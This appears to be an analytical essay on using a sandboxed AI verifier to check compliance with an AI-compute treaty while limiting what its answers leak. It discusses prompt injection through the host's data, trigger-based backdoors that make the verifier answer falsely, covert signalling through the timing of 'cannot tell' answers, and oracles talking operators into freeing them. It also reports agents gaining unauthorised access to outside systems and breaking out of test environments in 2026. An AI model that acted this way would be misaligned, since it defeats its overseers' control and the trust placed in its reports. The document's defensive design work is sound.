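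The TCME paper compares TCMEs with two cryptographic methods, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a function of their combined data without showing the data to each other. Warhead researchers adapted the zero-knowledge proof for their neutron detectors. The security of both methods rests on mathematical assumptions and, in some versions of multi-party computation, on the parties not colluding. Both also require the task to be written as a circuit of elementary operations, and larger circuits take more computation. A TCME takes one run of the model, however hard the task would be to write as a circuit. Cryptography is better for comparing two numbers and takes less computation, but nobody has a compact circuit for deciding whether a piece of software trains a model.

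Running a whole language model under encryption is possible but very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a rate of about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a model that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would need about three and a half days per verdict.

Shumailov and colleagues say that a TCME's guarantees are heuristic and therefore weaker than those of cryptography. They expect future work to improve these guarantees, but only up to a point, because human language is imprecise and there may be no exact function $F$ to check the answer against. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business protects its users' data, and both sides approve a prompt that outputs YES only if the business stores data "in a way that would endanger the customer in case of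 compromise". Although the output is a single word, the model has to decide what counts as endangering the customer. A prompt that asked whether the database contains unencrypted passwords would leave the model far less to decide, and an ordinary program might be able to answer it.

Their one experiment supports the same conclusion. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random graphs and asked whether a proposed three-colouring was valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. Its accuracy was 35%, and it recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. The models they tried more often managed to write a correct program for the check. Today's models are much stronger, so the score is only of historical interest, but the case for using a program on an exact task doesn't depend on it, because people can prove that a program is correct.

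In a footnote, Shumailov and colleagues say that the parties might give the machine limited authority to decide which queries to run. This may be convenient for companies that mostly trust each other, but in a verifier between rival states it would give the machine the discretion that the fixed question is meant to rule out.

Duddu and He point out that the 2025 paper doesn't explain in detail how to build a TCME. They built and tested their own, running models of seven to nine billion parameters in a TEE. In one task, the models had to answer free-text questions about a private document without disclosing certain details in it. Adversarial prompts made the undefended models disclose those details in 59% to 100% of outputs. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such prompts and added a second model to check and rewrite the answers, which reduced the rate to between 1% and 3%. The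 most accurate model scored 0.80 out of 1 with these defences and 0.81 without them. Answers took two or three seconds to generate and 8.6 seconds to check, plus 29.4 seconds when they needed rewriting.

These are measurements on test data, and Duddu and He describe their guarantees as empirical. Their task was also harder than the weekly check in one respect, since a verifier with three permitted answers has no free text to rewrite. The more useful part for a treaty is the way they tie an answer to the question that produced it. After each run, the hardware-backed system signs

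$$\sigma=\text{Sign}\big(\text{Hash}(\pi,\sigma_{\text{in}},\sigma_{M},\text{output}),\ \text{nonce}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the prompt, $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ commits to the inputs and $\sigma_M$ identifies the model's weights. The nonce is a fresh random number that prevents anyone from presenting an old signature as a new one. Changing a word of the prompt changes the hash. The signing and hashing added less than 0.2% to the running time.

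### Auditor in a box

Someone still has to write the prompt and get both sides to accept it. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (Penchas, Rinberg and a co-author, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. It is meant for AI companies that monitor customers' chats for misuse, where the customers have no technical means of checking what the companies look for. The company and the customer sign a joint Plan, and an open-source language model carries it out in a TEE. The system never runs a question outside the Plan, and both parties must sign again to change its scope.

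Rinberg and collaborators call the fuller design "auditor in a box". Its Plan is a graph of steps for taking in data, computing on it and releasing a result. Some steps are Python code, which both parties sign word for word. Others call a specific open model, which must follow written rules. The parties sign each step and the connections between steps, so neither can secretly reroute the data.

In the monitoring example, a language model first checks the company's question against the published monitoring policy and marks it valid or invalid. If the question is valid, the next step applies it to the chats. Ordinary code then looks for personal details and blocks results about very small groups, and a final policy check determines whether the company sees anything. In the demonstration, the company may ask only what share of a user's conversations concerned work, and it receives only totals.

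The two states wouldn't need the first filter, because they have already signed their only question. The filter is useful to a company that wants to keep submitting new questions under a general policy. But a language model then interprets that policy, and a badly drafted one could let through far more than the customer expected.

The design also gives a flagged party a set period in which to appeal. The designers reason that if the box flags something innocent, some evidence must exist that would clear it, and the flagged party has every reason to produce it. That party can submit a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error, and show that the flag disappears. Or it can propose a second question, whose answer might show, for example, that a flagged public figure's name is really the internal name of a product. The box evaluates both kinds of appeal under signed prompts,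 so that neither side can use an appeal to extract data or widen the scope. Because flags can be appealed, the designers would accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real violations.

A dishonest party could abuse the procedure by submitting slightly different appeals until one worked. To expose this, the box records every rejected question and every appeal, successful or not, in a public ledger from which nobody can delete entries. For a successful appeal, a model inside the TEE adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest party's record should show only occasional corrections, so a long series of failed attempts suggests that someone is looking for a loophole.

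This procedure would need changes before it could serve the 20 data centres. A host that had committed to its logs during the week couldn't correct them afterwards, because the fingerprints would no longer match. It could appeal only through a second question, which would count against the query budget or exceed it, and both states would have to agree on the wording during the dispute. The summaries in the ledger are free text, which falls outside the answer set, but the states could drop them and keep only the count of appeals. The designers' belief that their procedure can resolve basically any dispute seems too optimistic for a treaty, because the evidence in an honest host's favour might be more secret than the logs, or a hardware fault might have destroyed it.

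They are more cautious about two other problems. The first is that a host could hide instructions in its data to make the model give the wrong answer, and because the model is open, the host could test them on its own copy first. They suggest letting the Plan approve several models and picking one at random for each run, so that a trick has to work on all of them. The second is that a check on one set of records doesn't cover what happens outside them. They rely on a human auditor with wide access to return periodically and check for this, which would be hard to get a rival state to accept.

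The prototype is open source and runs its example Plans from start to finish in a real TEE, but it is still a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and a restart may erase the stored Plans. The designers say no counterparty with a real interest in breaking the system has tested it.

In a more realistic trial in the summer of 2026, the evaluation institute AVERI tested one of Google's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the test data and the model both stayed private to their owners. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the TEE ran only after both parties had approved the job, and that they fixed in advance who would receive the result. The encryption was expected to add less than 5% to the computing cost. The main expense was legal agreements, code review and coordination. Both parties wanted the test to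 succeed, so rival states should probably expect the drafting to take much longer than the computing.

### Why a question in plain language is easy to widen

A neutron counter can't measure something else without being rebuilt, and a program that adds up FLOP is useless for nearly everything else. A language model has no such built-in limit. The auditor in a box proposal points out that a classifier that searches conversations for bioweapon synthesis is the same system as one that searches them for political affiliation, given a different description of what to look for.

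Someone could change the question for the data centres in the same way, replacing "an undeclared training run above the agreed amount" with "a training run for military purposes". The machine would process the same logs and output the same three words. The change needs no new hardware or access, and counting the output bits wouldn't reveal it. A commenter on *On TEEs for privacy preserving monitoring in AI governance* objects to this whole class of systems because "there's not much distance" between monitoring that preserves privacy and monitoring that destroys it. That seems right about the machine. Any distance comes from the text the parties have signed and their ability to check that the machine is using it.

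The attestation therefore has to cover the prompt. If the prompt entered the TEE as ordinary data, an attestation of the program alone would be identical whatever the question was. Duddu and He's signed statement avoids this by including the prompt in the hash. It also includes the model, which is just as important because the model determines in practice what counts as a "training run". A newer model might classify some logs differently under the same prompt. To guard against this, the states could attach a set of invented logs with agreed answers to the specification, and rerun them before accepting any new model. If the new model gave a different answer on even one log, the states would have to negotiate it as a change to the question, even though the prompt's wording was the same.

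## Limiting the answer: how many bits leave, and what they can reveal

After the two states agree on a question and a model, the host still has to worry about what the inspecting party could learn from the answers. The inspecting party will receive 1,040 answers a year and can keep them all and study them together. Information theory sets a firm upper limit on how much information the answers can carry, but that limit applies only to the answers themselves and counts every bit equally, regardless of its importance.

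### The basic bound

Suppose the inspecting party asks $K$ questions, each with $A$ possible answers. Two questions with three possible answers each can produce nine different pairs, and $K$ questions can produce $A^K$ different sequences. If $X$ is the host's secret and $Y$ is the sequence of answers, then

$$I(X;Y)\le H(Y)\le\log_2(A^K)=K\log_2 A.$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the sequence, which measures its unpredictability in bits. $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that information that concerns the secret. The answers can't give the inspecting party more information about the secret than they contain in total, and they contain the most when every sequence is equally likely.

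This limit still holds if the inspector chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. The choice adds no new information from the host, so there are still only $A^K$ ways for the exchange to go. Each bit can also at most double the inspector's chance of guessing the secret correctly. These limits assume that no information gets out except through the answers.

In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), Antony Rowstron of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency applies the bound to a system in which an AI agent inside a TEE answers questions about private data. The agent can reply only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions releases at most 80 bits.

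Those 80 bits include what the inspecting party was entitled to learn as well as any leakage, so no useful check could reduce the figure to zero. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) calculates a minimum for a test of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. If the two are equally likely, and the test accepts all genuine evidence and 5.8% of fakes, each decision must reveal at least 0.81 bits about the source. A plain accept or reject reveals one bit, so restricting the output further could save at most 0.19 bits.

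### Reading out a secret one answer at a time

An inspector who can choose the questions can copy a secret even from a machine that only answers yes or no. To copy an encryption key, the inspector asks whether the first bit is 1, then whether the second bit is 1, and so on. Rowstron notes that a secret of $L$ bits takes exactly $L$ questions. The inspector can also find a number this way. If a site has fewer than 32,768 chips, the inspector can ask whether it has at least 16,384, then halve the remaining range with each question, and get the exact number after 15 questions.

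Rowstron argues that an 80-bit limit makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit key. This holds for a single session, which would leave at least 176 bits unknown. But three sessions could carry 240 bits, leaving only 65,536 possible keys, which a computer could try very quickly. A fourth session could reveal the remaining 16 bits. The query budget therefore has to cover every session for as long as the secret needs protecting. That period can be short for a key, which the host can replace after every session, but a host can't replace a training method nearly as often.

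In the running example, 1,040 checks with two possible answers release at most 1,040 bits a year. Adding "cannot tell" as a third answer raises this to $1{,}040\times\log_2 3$, or about 1,650 bits (206 bytes), half of them about each state's sites. Copying a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters at this rate would take nearly five billion years, so the limit makes it impractical to steal model weights through the answers. It gives much less protection to a secret that fits into a sentence, such as which of two designs a laboratory has chosen for its next model.

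The fixed question makes copying harder than the bound suggests, since the inspecting party can't ask about keys or chip counts. The usual answers are also fairly predictable. *Market tallies* (2026), a paper on market design, distinguishes two measures of disclosure: the number of possible announcements and the information they are expected to convey. If 95% of the verifier's answers were "no", 4% "cannot tell" and 1% "yes", each would convey about 0.32 bits on average, or about 335 bits a year in total.

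A host would still be unwise to rely on the lower number, because it assumes that the verifier answers honestly. Someone could have trained the model to send a message by answering "cannot tell" on chosen checks. If all the other answers were "no", 21 false "cannot tell" answers among the year's 1,040 could carry about 145 bits, encoded in which checks received them. The verifier would still be right 98% of the time. *When Honesty Is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) proves a related result about debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue a case before a judge. Small departures from an honest participant's behaviour can leave task performance nearly unchanged while disclosure builds up over the exchange. Checking a verifier's accuracy would therefore not show whether it was also leaking information.

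### Outputs that nobody listed

The bound holds only if $A$ includes everything the inspecting party can observe. Error messages and silence count as extra answers, which is why Rowstron includes "unsure" and "error" among the four outputs. If the verifier tends to crash on one kind of training software, even an aborted check hints that this kind was in use.

Response time can carry much more information than the answer does. If the verifier may reply at any moment within 20 minutes, and the inspecting party can time the reply to the second, each of the three answers can arrive at 1,200 different times.

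| What the inspecting party observes in each check | Possible outcomes | Most bits in 1,040 checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1,040 |
| Yes, no or cannot tell | 3 | about 1,650 |
| The same three, an error or no reply | 5 | about 2,400 |
| Yes, no or cannot tell, timed to the second over 20 minutes | 3,600 | about 12,300 |

The remedy, which the warhead instruments used, is to give every result after the same interval. Rowstron suggests 20 minutes but did not build this into the prototype. Every check then takes as long as the slowest one. If the verifier hasn't finished when the time is up, it has to output "cannot tell", so a short deadline produces more unclear results and reveals which weeks' logs were hard to analyse. A weekly check could easily allow a full day, which makes this one of the less burdensome precautions.

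*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying what commercial AI services run, is a useful model for the specification. It lists everything a customer can observe besides the text of the reply, including the timing, the errors, the refusal codes and the number of tokens the model used, which reveals the length of its hidden reasoning. A verifier's invoice would be better without a token count, since a high count might mean that the site's software was unusual. The design also publishes a log of outages, but each declared outage applies to a whole group of customers, so it doesn't single out one customer's data. It deliberately leaves out any global count of requests, because a customer could use it to work out how busy the service was.

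The choice of what to check can also reveal information. The two states avoid this by checking every site every week. If they checked only one site a week to save money, and let the AI verifier choose it based on earlier logs, naming one of the 20 sites would convey up to 4.3 bits, more than the verdict that follows. If the inspecting party chose the site, it would reveal its suspicions to the host. A random draw, like the one in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, avoids both problems as long as neither side can influence it.

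### What a few bits can be worth

The number of bits released doesn't determine how much they matter. One bit can reveal whether a rival has begun training the system its government considers decisive, and the rival might rather disclose a megabyte of routine logs than that one bit. Negotiators can limit the number of answers, but they also have to consider what each one would reveal.

Even the answer "cannot tell" reveals that a site's records had gaps. With the lower weekly threshold of $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a 42-minute gap would be enough to produce it. A year of such answers would give the inspecting party a rough record of when the other state's monitoring equipment had failed. If the equipment fails together with the chips, that record would also show how reliable the data centres are. Daley warns that outage patterns could reveal the reliability of a country's computing base, and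 that a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

A "no" can be revealing too, even though the verifier discloses nothing else. At the same threshold, it means that undeclared training took up at most about 1% of the site's normal weekly output. If a satellite shows the site's cooling system working at full capacity all week, and the host has declared no training run there, then the chips were doing something other than training. They might have been serving customers, but if the site has no commercial customers, an analyst would start to consider intelligence or military work.

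This is collateral inference, in which someone combines harmless facts to work out one that the host meant to keep secret. Dwork et al. (2026) give an example from official statistics in *An American privacy emergency*. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The statistics office never publishes a figure for a single business, only totals that cover at least two. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose that the office publishes the following three totals:

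- the county's two breweries employ 48 people;
- the two publicly owned businesses employ 40;
- the two beer-related businesses in South Bend employ 28.

The first two totals both include the North Bend brewery. Adding them and subtracting the third cancels out everyone in South Bend, which leaves twice the brewery's workforce:

$$\frac{48+40-28}{2}=30.$$

Finding this number required no leak or dishonest official. A treaty body faces a harder problem, because it can't control what other facts a rival will combine with the answers. Among these facts, Daley lists power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. The host must also consider what a rival could infer years later by giving the stored answers to better AI systems.

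Daley proposes a standard called "filterability", under which monitoring should keep evidence of compliance separate from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A technical body would test how much information leaks when someone queries the system repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure as showing that researchers can measure and reduce this leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that it does not establish filterability for a whole agreement against a state adversary. No safeguard in the verifier can stop a national intelligence service from drawing conclusions from its own sources.

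Testers could give two teams of analysts the same satellite images and public records of the 20 data centres, and give only one team a year of verdicts. Both teams would then try to predict things the host wants to hide, such as the date of its next large training run. The difference in their success would be an estimate of how much the verdicts helped. That estimate would apply only to those analysts and those secrets, while the bound on bits holds against anyone.

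### A gate outside the model

Recent tests suggest that telling a model to reveal nothing beyond its answer is not a dependable way to limit what it reveals. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models each received a secret number. They refused all 160 direct requests for it, including an order to repeat their instructions word for word. But the number influenced their replies to unrelated, harmless prompts enough for a decoder to detect it. Stronger models appeared to leak more, though removing either of two particular models made the pattern statistically insignificant.

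*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found the same kind of leak in stories. A model told to keep the word "lighthouse" secret wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase every evening to check a great lens. From stories like this one, a guesser could pick the secret word out of two candidates 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. An AI verifier that wrote a paragraph to justify each verdict might leak information in the same way, even if no one had tampered with it.

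Repeated use makes such leaks worse. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes results from CIMemories, a benchmark that gives models invented personal profiles and checks whether they disclose details where they shouldn't. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from one to 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. The model disclosed different details on different runs. This matters even when nobody is attacking the system. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three AI agents 12 realistic tasks with no adversary, and none completed all of them both correctly and safely.

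The stronger remedy is a deterministic gate, a short ordinary program between the model and the outside world. It passes on the words "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", and replaces anything else with "cannot tell". Rowstron's prototype has a hard-coded filter of this kind. The gate releases only one of these three words whatever the model produces, even if someone tricks the model into trying to print an entire log. Both sides can read the few lines of code that enforce this limit. The gate does not affect whether the word is correct or what the inspecting party can infer from it.

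Restricting the output means that nobody outside gets an explanation. Rowstron's system partly solves this problem for the host by encrypting a full record of the agent's reasoning with the host's key. A host that has received a false "yes" can then see what went wrong and decide whether to show the record to others. The inspecting party gets no such help when it doubts a "no".

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also limits disclosure to predefined signals. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) argues that such output controls are insufficient and that users should be able to inspect every disclosure. A host could easily inspect one-word answers, and should get a copy of each. But it couldn't tell from the word alone whether a "cannot tell" was honest or part of a hidden message. To find out, it would have to look at the logs and the reasoning behind the answer. The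 host also shouldn't be able to block an answer, because a blocked answer would be a fourth output that the host controls.

A majority gate makes hidden messages harder to send. The states could run five models from different developers on the same logs and release an answer only if at least three agree, with "cannot tell" in all other cases. The auditor in a box instead picks a model at random, so one corrupt model among five would decide about a fifth of the answers. Under a majority rule, it could change the result only when fewer than three of the other four agreed. The same number of bits can leave, but it takes three corrupt models to control them fully.

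Voting would also reduce accidental errors. If each model were wrong 5% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But their errors won't be independent, because developers train their models on much the same text, so if one model misjudges an unusual log, the others may well misjudge it too. The two states would also have to run and examine five models instead of one.

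### Fewer answers, or less exact ones

The simplest way to release fewer bits is to give fewer answers. If the verifier combined each state's ten sites into a single weekly result, it would give 104 answers a year instead of 1,040, and the limit would fall from about 1,650 bits to about 165. Combining the sites would also make it harder to trace an outage to a particular one.

Batching also helps if the verifier adds up the undeclared training at all ten sites before comparing it with a threshold. The threshold could be $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP for all ten sites together, instead of $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP per site, and give the same protection against a run split among them. A single site could then run an undeclared experiment ten times as large, provided that the other sites had done very little undeclared training that week.

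Batching ten sites into one answer causes problems when something goes wrong. If each site has a 2% chance of an unclear result in a given week, and one unclear site makes the whole batch unclear, the state will get "cannot tell" in about 18% of weeks. A "yes" no longer identifies the site, and finding it could take four more yes-or-no questions, which the budget would have to allow for. Batching over time is more dangerous, because a forbidden run might need only a little over two weeks, and an annual answer could arrive long after it had finished. The machine that combines the results also receives data from all ten sites, which makes it a more attractive target.

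The other approach is to make answers deliberately inexact. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much random noise this takes. A procedure $M$ meets the standard with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, an observer sees nearly the same outputs whether or not a given record is included, whatever else the observer knows. Differential privacy therefore protects against collateral inference in a way that counting bits does not. Dwork et al. call it the best known way to get the most useful data for a given level of privacy.

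Differential privacy suits large statistical tables better than single verdicts. The most direct way to apply it to a yes-or-no answer is to give the wrong answer some of the time. With $\varepsilon$ at about 1.1, the verifier would give the correct answer only 75% of the time, and no state could act on an accusation with those odds. The protection also weakens with repeated answers, because their $\varepsilon$ values add up. If the same fact affected 52 weekly answers, the total would be about 57, which guarantees almost no privacy. An inspector could infer the fact from whichever answer was more common.

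Adding noise to the measured amount of computation before comparing it with the threshold does less damage, because only cases near the threshold become unreliable. Suppose the threshold is $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP and the noise follows a Laplace distribution, a standard choice, with a scale of $5\times10^{21}$. Adding or removing one job of up to $5\times10^{21}$ FLOP could then change the probability of either answer by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. A site that used half the permitted amount would get a false "yes" in about 0.3% of checks. If all ten of a state's sites were in that position, the state could expect nearly two false accusations a year. A site that exceeded the threshold by 10% would go undetected in about 18% of checks. Neither side could be allowed to generate the noise alone, because it could then choose the answer in close cases.

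Adding noise to a verifier's answers may be harder politically than mathematically. In June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce banned added noise from all Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis publications. Under the order, "coarsening", such as rounding or grouping figures, is the preferred method, and officials may withhold figures only as a last resort. Desfontaines replies in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away the tools doesn't remove the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. A narrow verifier also relies mostly on coarsening, since a one-word verdict is an extreme form of it and batching is another. As the brewery example shows, someone can undo coarsening by combining totals. Even so, a government that won't accept random noise in its own employment statistics is unlikely to welcome it in a verdict on a rival's data centres, especially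 when any state that received a "yes" could blame the noise.

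## Keeping the verifier from acting: which powers to withhold

A gate that passes only three words restricts the verifier's answer but not its other actions. A model with a network connection could send data out without going through the gate, and one with write access to the host's computers could change the logs it is supposed to read. Calling a verifier non-agentic therefore means little unless the specification lists the powers it lacks.

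### Five powers

| Power withheld | What a verifier could do with it | Limit that its absence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that change anything | Edit logs, stop jobs, alter its own code | No power to act |
| Network access | Send data out, receive new instructions | The answer set and the signed specification |
| Memory across checks | Build up a profile of a site, carry a plan from week to week | Deletion after each check |
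| Choice of what to inspect next | Demand more records, pick the next site | The fixed question |
| Any part in the response to a violation | Block chips, recommend penalties | Decisions stay with officials |

The verifier still needs tools to open files and do arithmetic, and it may have to run some of the host's code to find out what that code does. The specification can allow tools that only read, or that write to temporary storage inside the sealed environment. If the states want to catch a run split over many weeks, a short ordinary program can keep a single running total without ever showing it to the model.

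Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give a reason to withhold several powers at once. They think dangerous agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control, but agency comes in degrees, so they restrict both affordances and goals. The powers in the table are mostly affordances. Memory also matters for goals, because a system needs some persistent state to keep track of a goal it is pursuing. However, the verifier runs on the same weights every week, and wiping its memory would not remove a preference that training had put in those weights.

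### From a fixed test to an open-ended investigator

A hard-coded test has the least freedom, since programmers specify the whole analysis in advance, and it catches the violations they thought of. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that planning this far ahead can be difficult, though rules on how hosts format their records would help.

A model that classifies each job once, from a fixed package of records, can also recognise training software that nobody anticipated. It fails if the package doesn't include the revealing file. A budgeted searcher, such as Rowstron's prototype, chooses which files to open from a fixed set, up to an agreed limit.

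Suppose a site runs 4,000 jobs in a week, eight of them belong to a hidden run, and the verifier has time to read the code of 200. If it picks jobs at random, it has about a 34% chance of reading at least one of the eight. If clues in file names and sizes raised each hidden job's chance of selection from 5% to 50%, independently of the others, that chance would rise to more than 99%. After finding one hidden job, the verifier could trace the rest by looking for the job that saved the model this one loaded. A host that knew which clues the verifier followed would try to make its hidden jobs look routine.

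An open-ended investigator could request records outside the original set, compare sites, devise new tests and question staff. It has the best chance of catching a run that a state has spread over ten sites or left out of the logs. It must be able to choose what to inspect, and it probably also needs memory and a way to communicate.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares hard-coded tests with human and AI auditors, who design new tests as they learn more. To prevent leaks, the parties could decide how much human auditors receive, from a single yes or no to unlimited results, or physically isolate volunteers. An AI auditor could examine everything and release one word, and the operators can wipe its memory. This protects confidentiality but doesn't make the auditor narrow, because it might have chosen every test that led to the word. For the 20 data centres, a budgeted searcher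 seems to be about the most freedom the list of withheld powers allows, and only if the question and the set of files stay fixed.

### Oracles

The idea of confining a powerful AI to answering questions is older than today's language models. *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), calls such a system an Oracle AI and finds that even this limited system is considerably hard to control. Its answers affect the people who read them, so a sufficiently clever oracle might talk its operators into giving it more power.

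Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows at least one message that would get it released. A "low-bandwidth" oracle can't send that message because it must choose from a list of answers that people consider safe, in the extreme case only yes and no. The verifier's answer set limits its messages in the same way, though the earlier reason for that limit was to protect the host's secrets.

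The oracle's reward must also be episodic, meaning it depends only on the next answer. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. If people trust any message of up to five bits, and two oracles each supply half of a ten-bit answer, the pair can send any of 1,024 messages that nobody has vetted. A verifier that answers 1,040 times a year poses a similar risk, because the states have approved three words but not every sequence of them.

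Armstrong and O'Rourke also restrict the questions. The worst ones let the oracle make an answer true by giving it, as when a stock tip sends the price up. A good question has the same best answer whether or not anyone hears it. If $L$ is the list of answers, $R(o')$ the reward for answer $o'$, and $o=\varnothing$ means that the oracle stays silent, then

$$\arg\max_{o'\in L}\mathbb{E}[R(o')\mid o=\varnothing]=\arg\max_{o'\in L}\mathbb{E}[R(o')].$$

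The weekly question meets this condition because no verdict can change what a data centre did last week. A question about the future, such as "Is this site preparing a forbidden run?", might not, because a "yes" could lead the host to cancel or hurry the run, which would give the verifier influence over what it reports on.

### Why a short list of answers is not enough

Armstrong and O'Rourke can treat "yes" and "no" as safe because neither is likely to free the oracle. In arms control, the permitted answers can themselves cause harm, because an untrustworthy model can still choose when to output "yes", however few bits it is allowed.

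A forbidden run at one site needs only a little over two weeks, so three false "no" answers might be enough to hide it. If the verifier answered the year's other 1,037 checks correctly, its accuracy would be 99.7%, and a test on ordinary logs would probably find nothing wrong. This could happen even if the model had no goals of its own, because someone could have trained it to answer "no" whenever a certain string appears in the logs. A false "yes" could be just as harmful if it came a few days before a vote on renewing the treaty.

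Without memory or a network, the model would have to work out the time and place from the logs. The states could make this harder by replacing dates and site names with neutral labels before the model reads the logs, but software versions alone would still give a rough date.

### Training a verifier with no stake in its answer

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that is meant to lack both the motive and the means to act. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system keeps no state between questions. Each question has one correct probability given the data and the theories, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. A real neural network would only approximate such a system.

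The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), adds two requirements for training. One is consequence invariance, which means that the effects of the system's answers may not feed back into its training. For the data centres, this would mean training the verifier on a fixed set of example logs and never rewarding it for a verdict that pleased a government.

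The other requirement is to record most of what people write as claims instead of facts. If a host labels a job "evaluation", the system should record only that the host called it an evaluation, then estimate whether it was one. This would be very useful in a verifier, but the paper only specifies what the conversion must achieve and gives no algorithm for it.

A Scientist AI outputs a probability, which ordinary code could turn into one of the three permitted answers. The states might agree on "yes" above 95%, "no" below 5% and "cannot tell" in between. A government worried about missed violations might prefer to train the model to treat them as twice as serious as false alarms. By the 2025 paper's definition, a classifier that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has a preference. It would be better to adjust the thresholds to reflect the government's concern, since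 both sides can read and negotiate them.

The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. The argument is much weaker for a treaty, where three wrong answers could hide a forbidden run. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it requires that nobody has adversarially selected the training data, which rival states would find hard to guarantee. Consequence invariance still seems a sensible rule for training a verifier, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the resulting verifier is safe.

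It also doesn't stop people from building an agent around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, and have other software carry out the answers. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that agentic extensions are a direction of its current work.

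### Do useful tools turn into agents?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only inform people will lose out to systems that act, partly for economic reasons. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, so the owner has a strong incentive to remove the human. Branwen accepts that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

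The economic argument is weaker for a weekly check. Suppose the verifier takes a day and officials take two more to respond. Removing the officials would save two days, which matters little when a run takes two weeks. Competitors also can't replace the verifier with a more autonomous product, because both states must sign any change. But a site with ten times as many chips could finish the same run in about a day and a half. Weekly checks would then be too slow, and calls for an automatic response would be hard to resist.

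Branwen also argues that agents are better even at answering questions, because they can choose which data to examine and how long to spend on it. Similarly, a medical trial that may stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. This applies to the verifier, as the search through 4,000 jobs illustrates. But Branwen counts many things as actions, from focusing on part of an input to running experiments in the outside world. A verifier can choose the order in which it reads files without having any power outside its sealed environment, so the argument supports giving it a search budget but is a poor reason to give it a network connection.

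*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool act, because the plan should make good use of the owner's resources and the tool is one of them. A verifier with a fixed question avoids this problem because nobody asks it for a plan. That would change if the states asked it to recommend site visits.

### What agents did in 2026

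Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had gone well beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic later explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

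A verifier with no network can't break into another organisation's systems. Anthropic's misconfigured tests were also supposed to have no network, but the people running them were wrong about their own equipment, and telling the model it was offline gave no protection. The two states should therefore leave network hardware out of the machine and both check that it is missing. OpenAI's case is a reason to be wary of software isolation, especially if the verifier runs the host's code.

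The known intrusions were rare. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic found a fourth case, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth case, so others may have been missed too. The count is also weak evidence of how often a verifier might lie, because a false "no", unlike an intrusion, leaves no traces on other people's computers.

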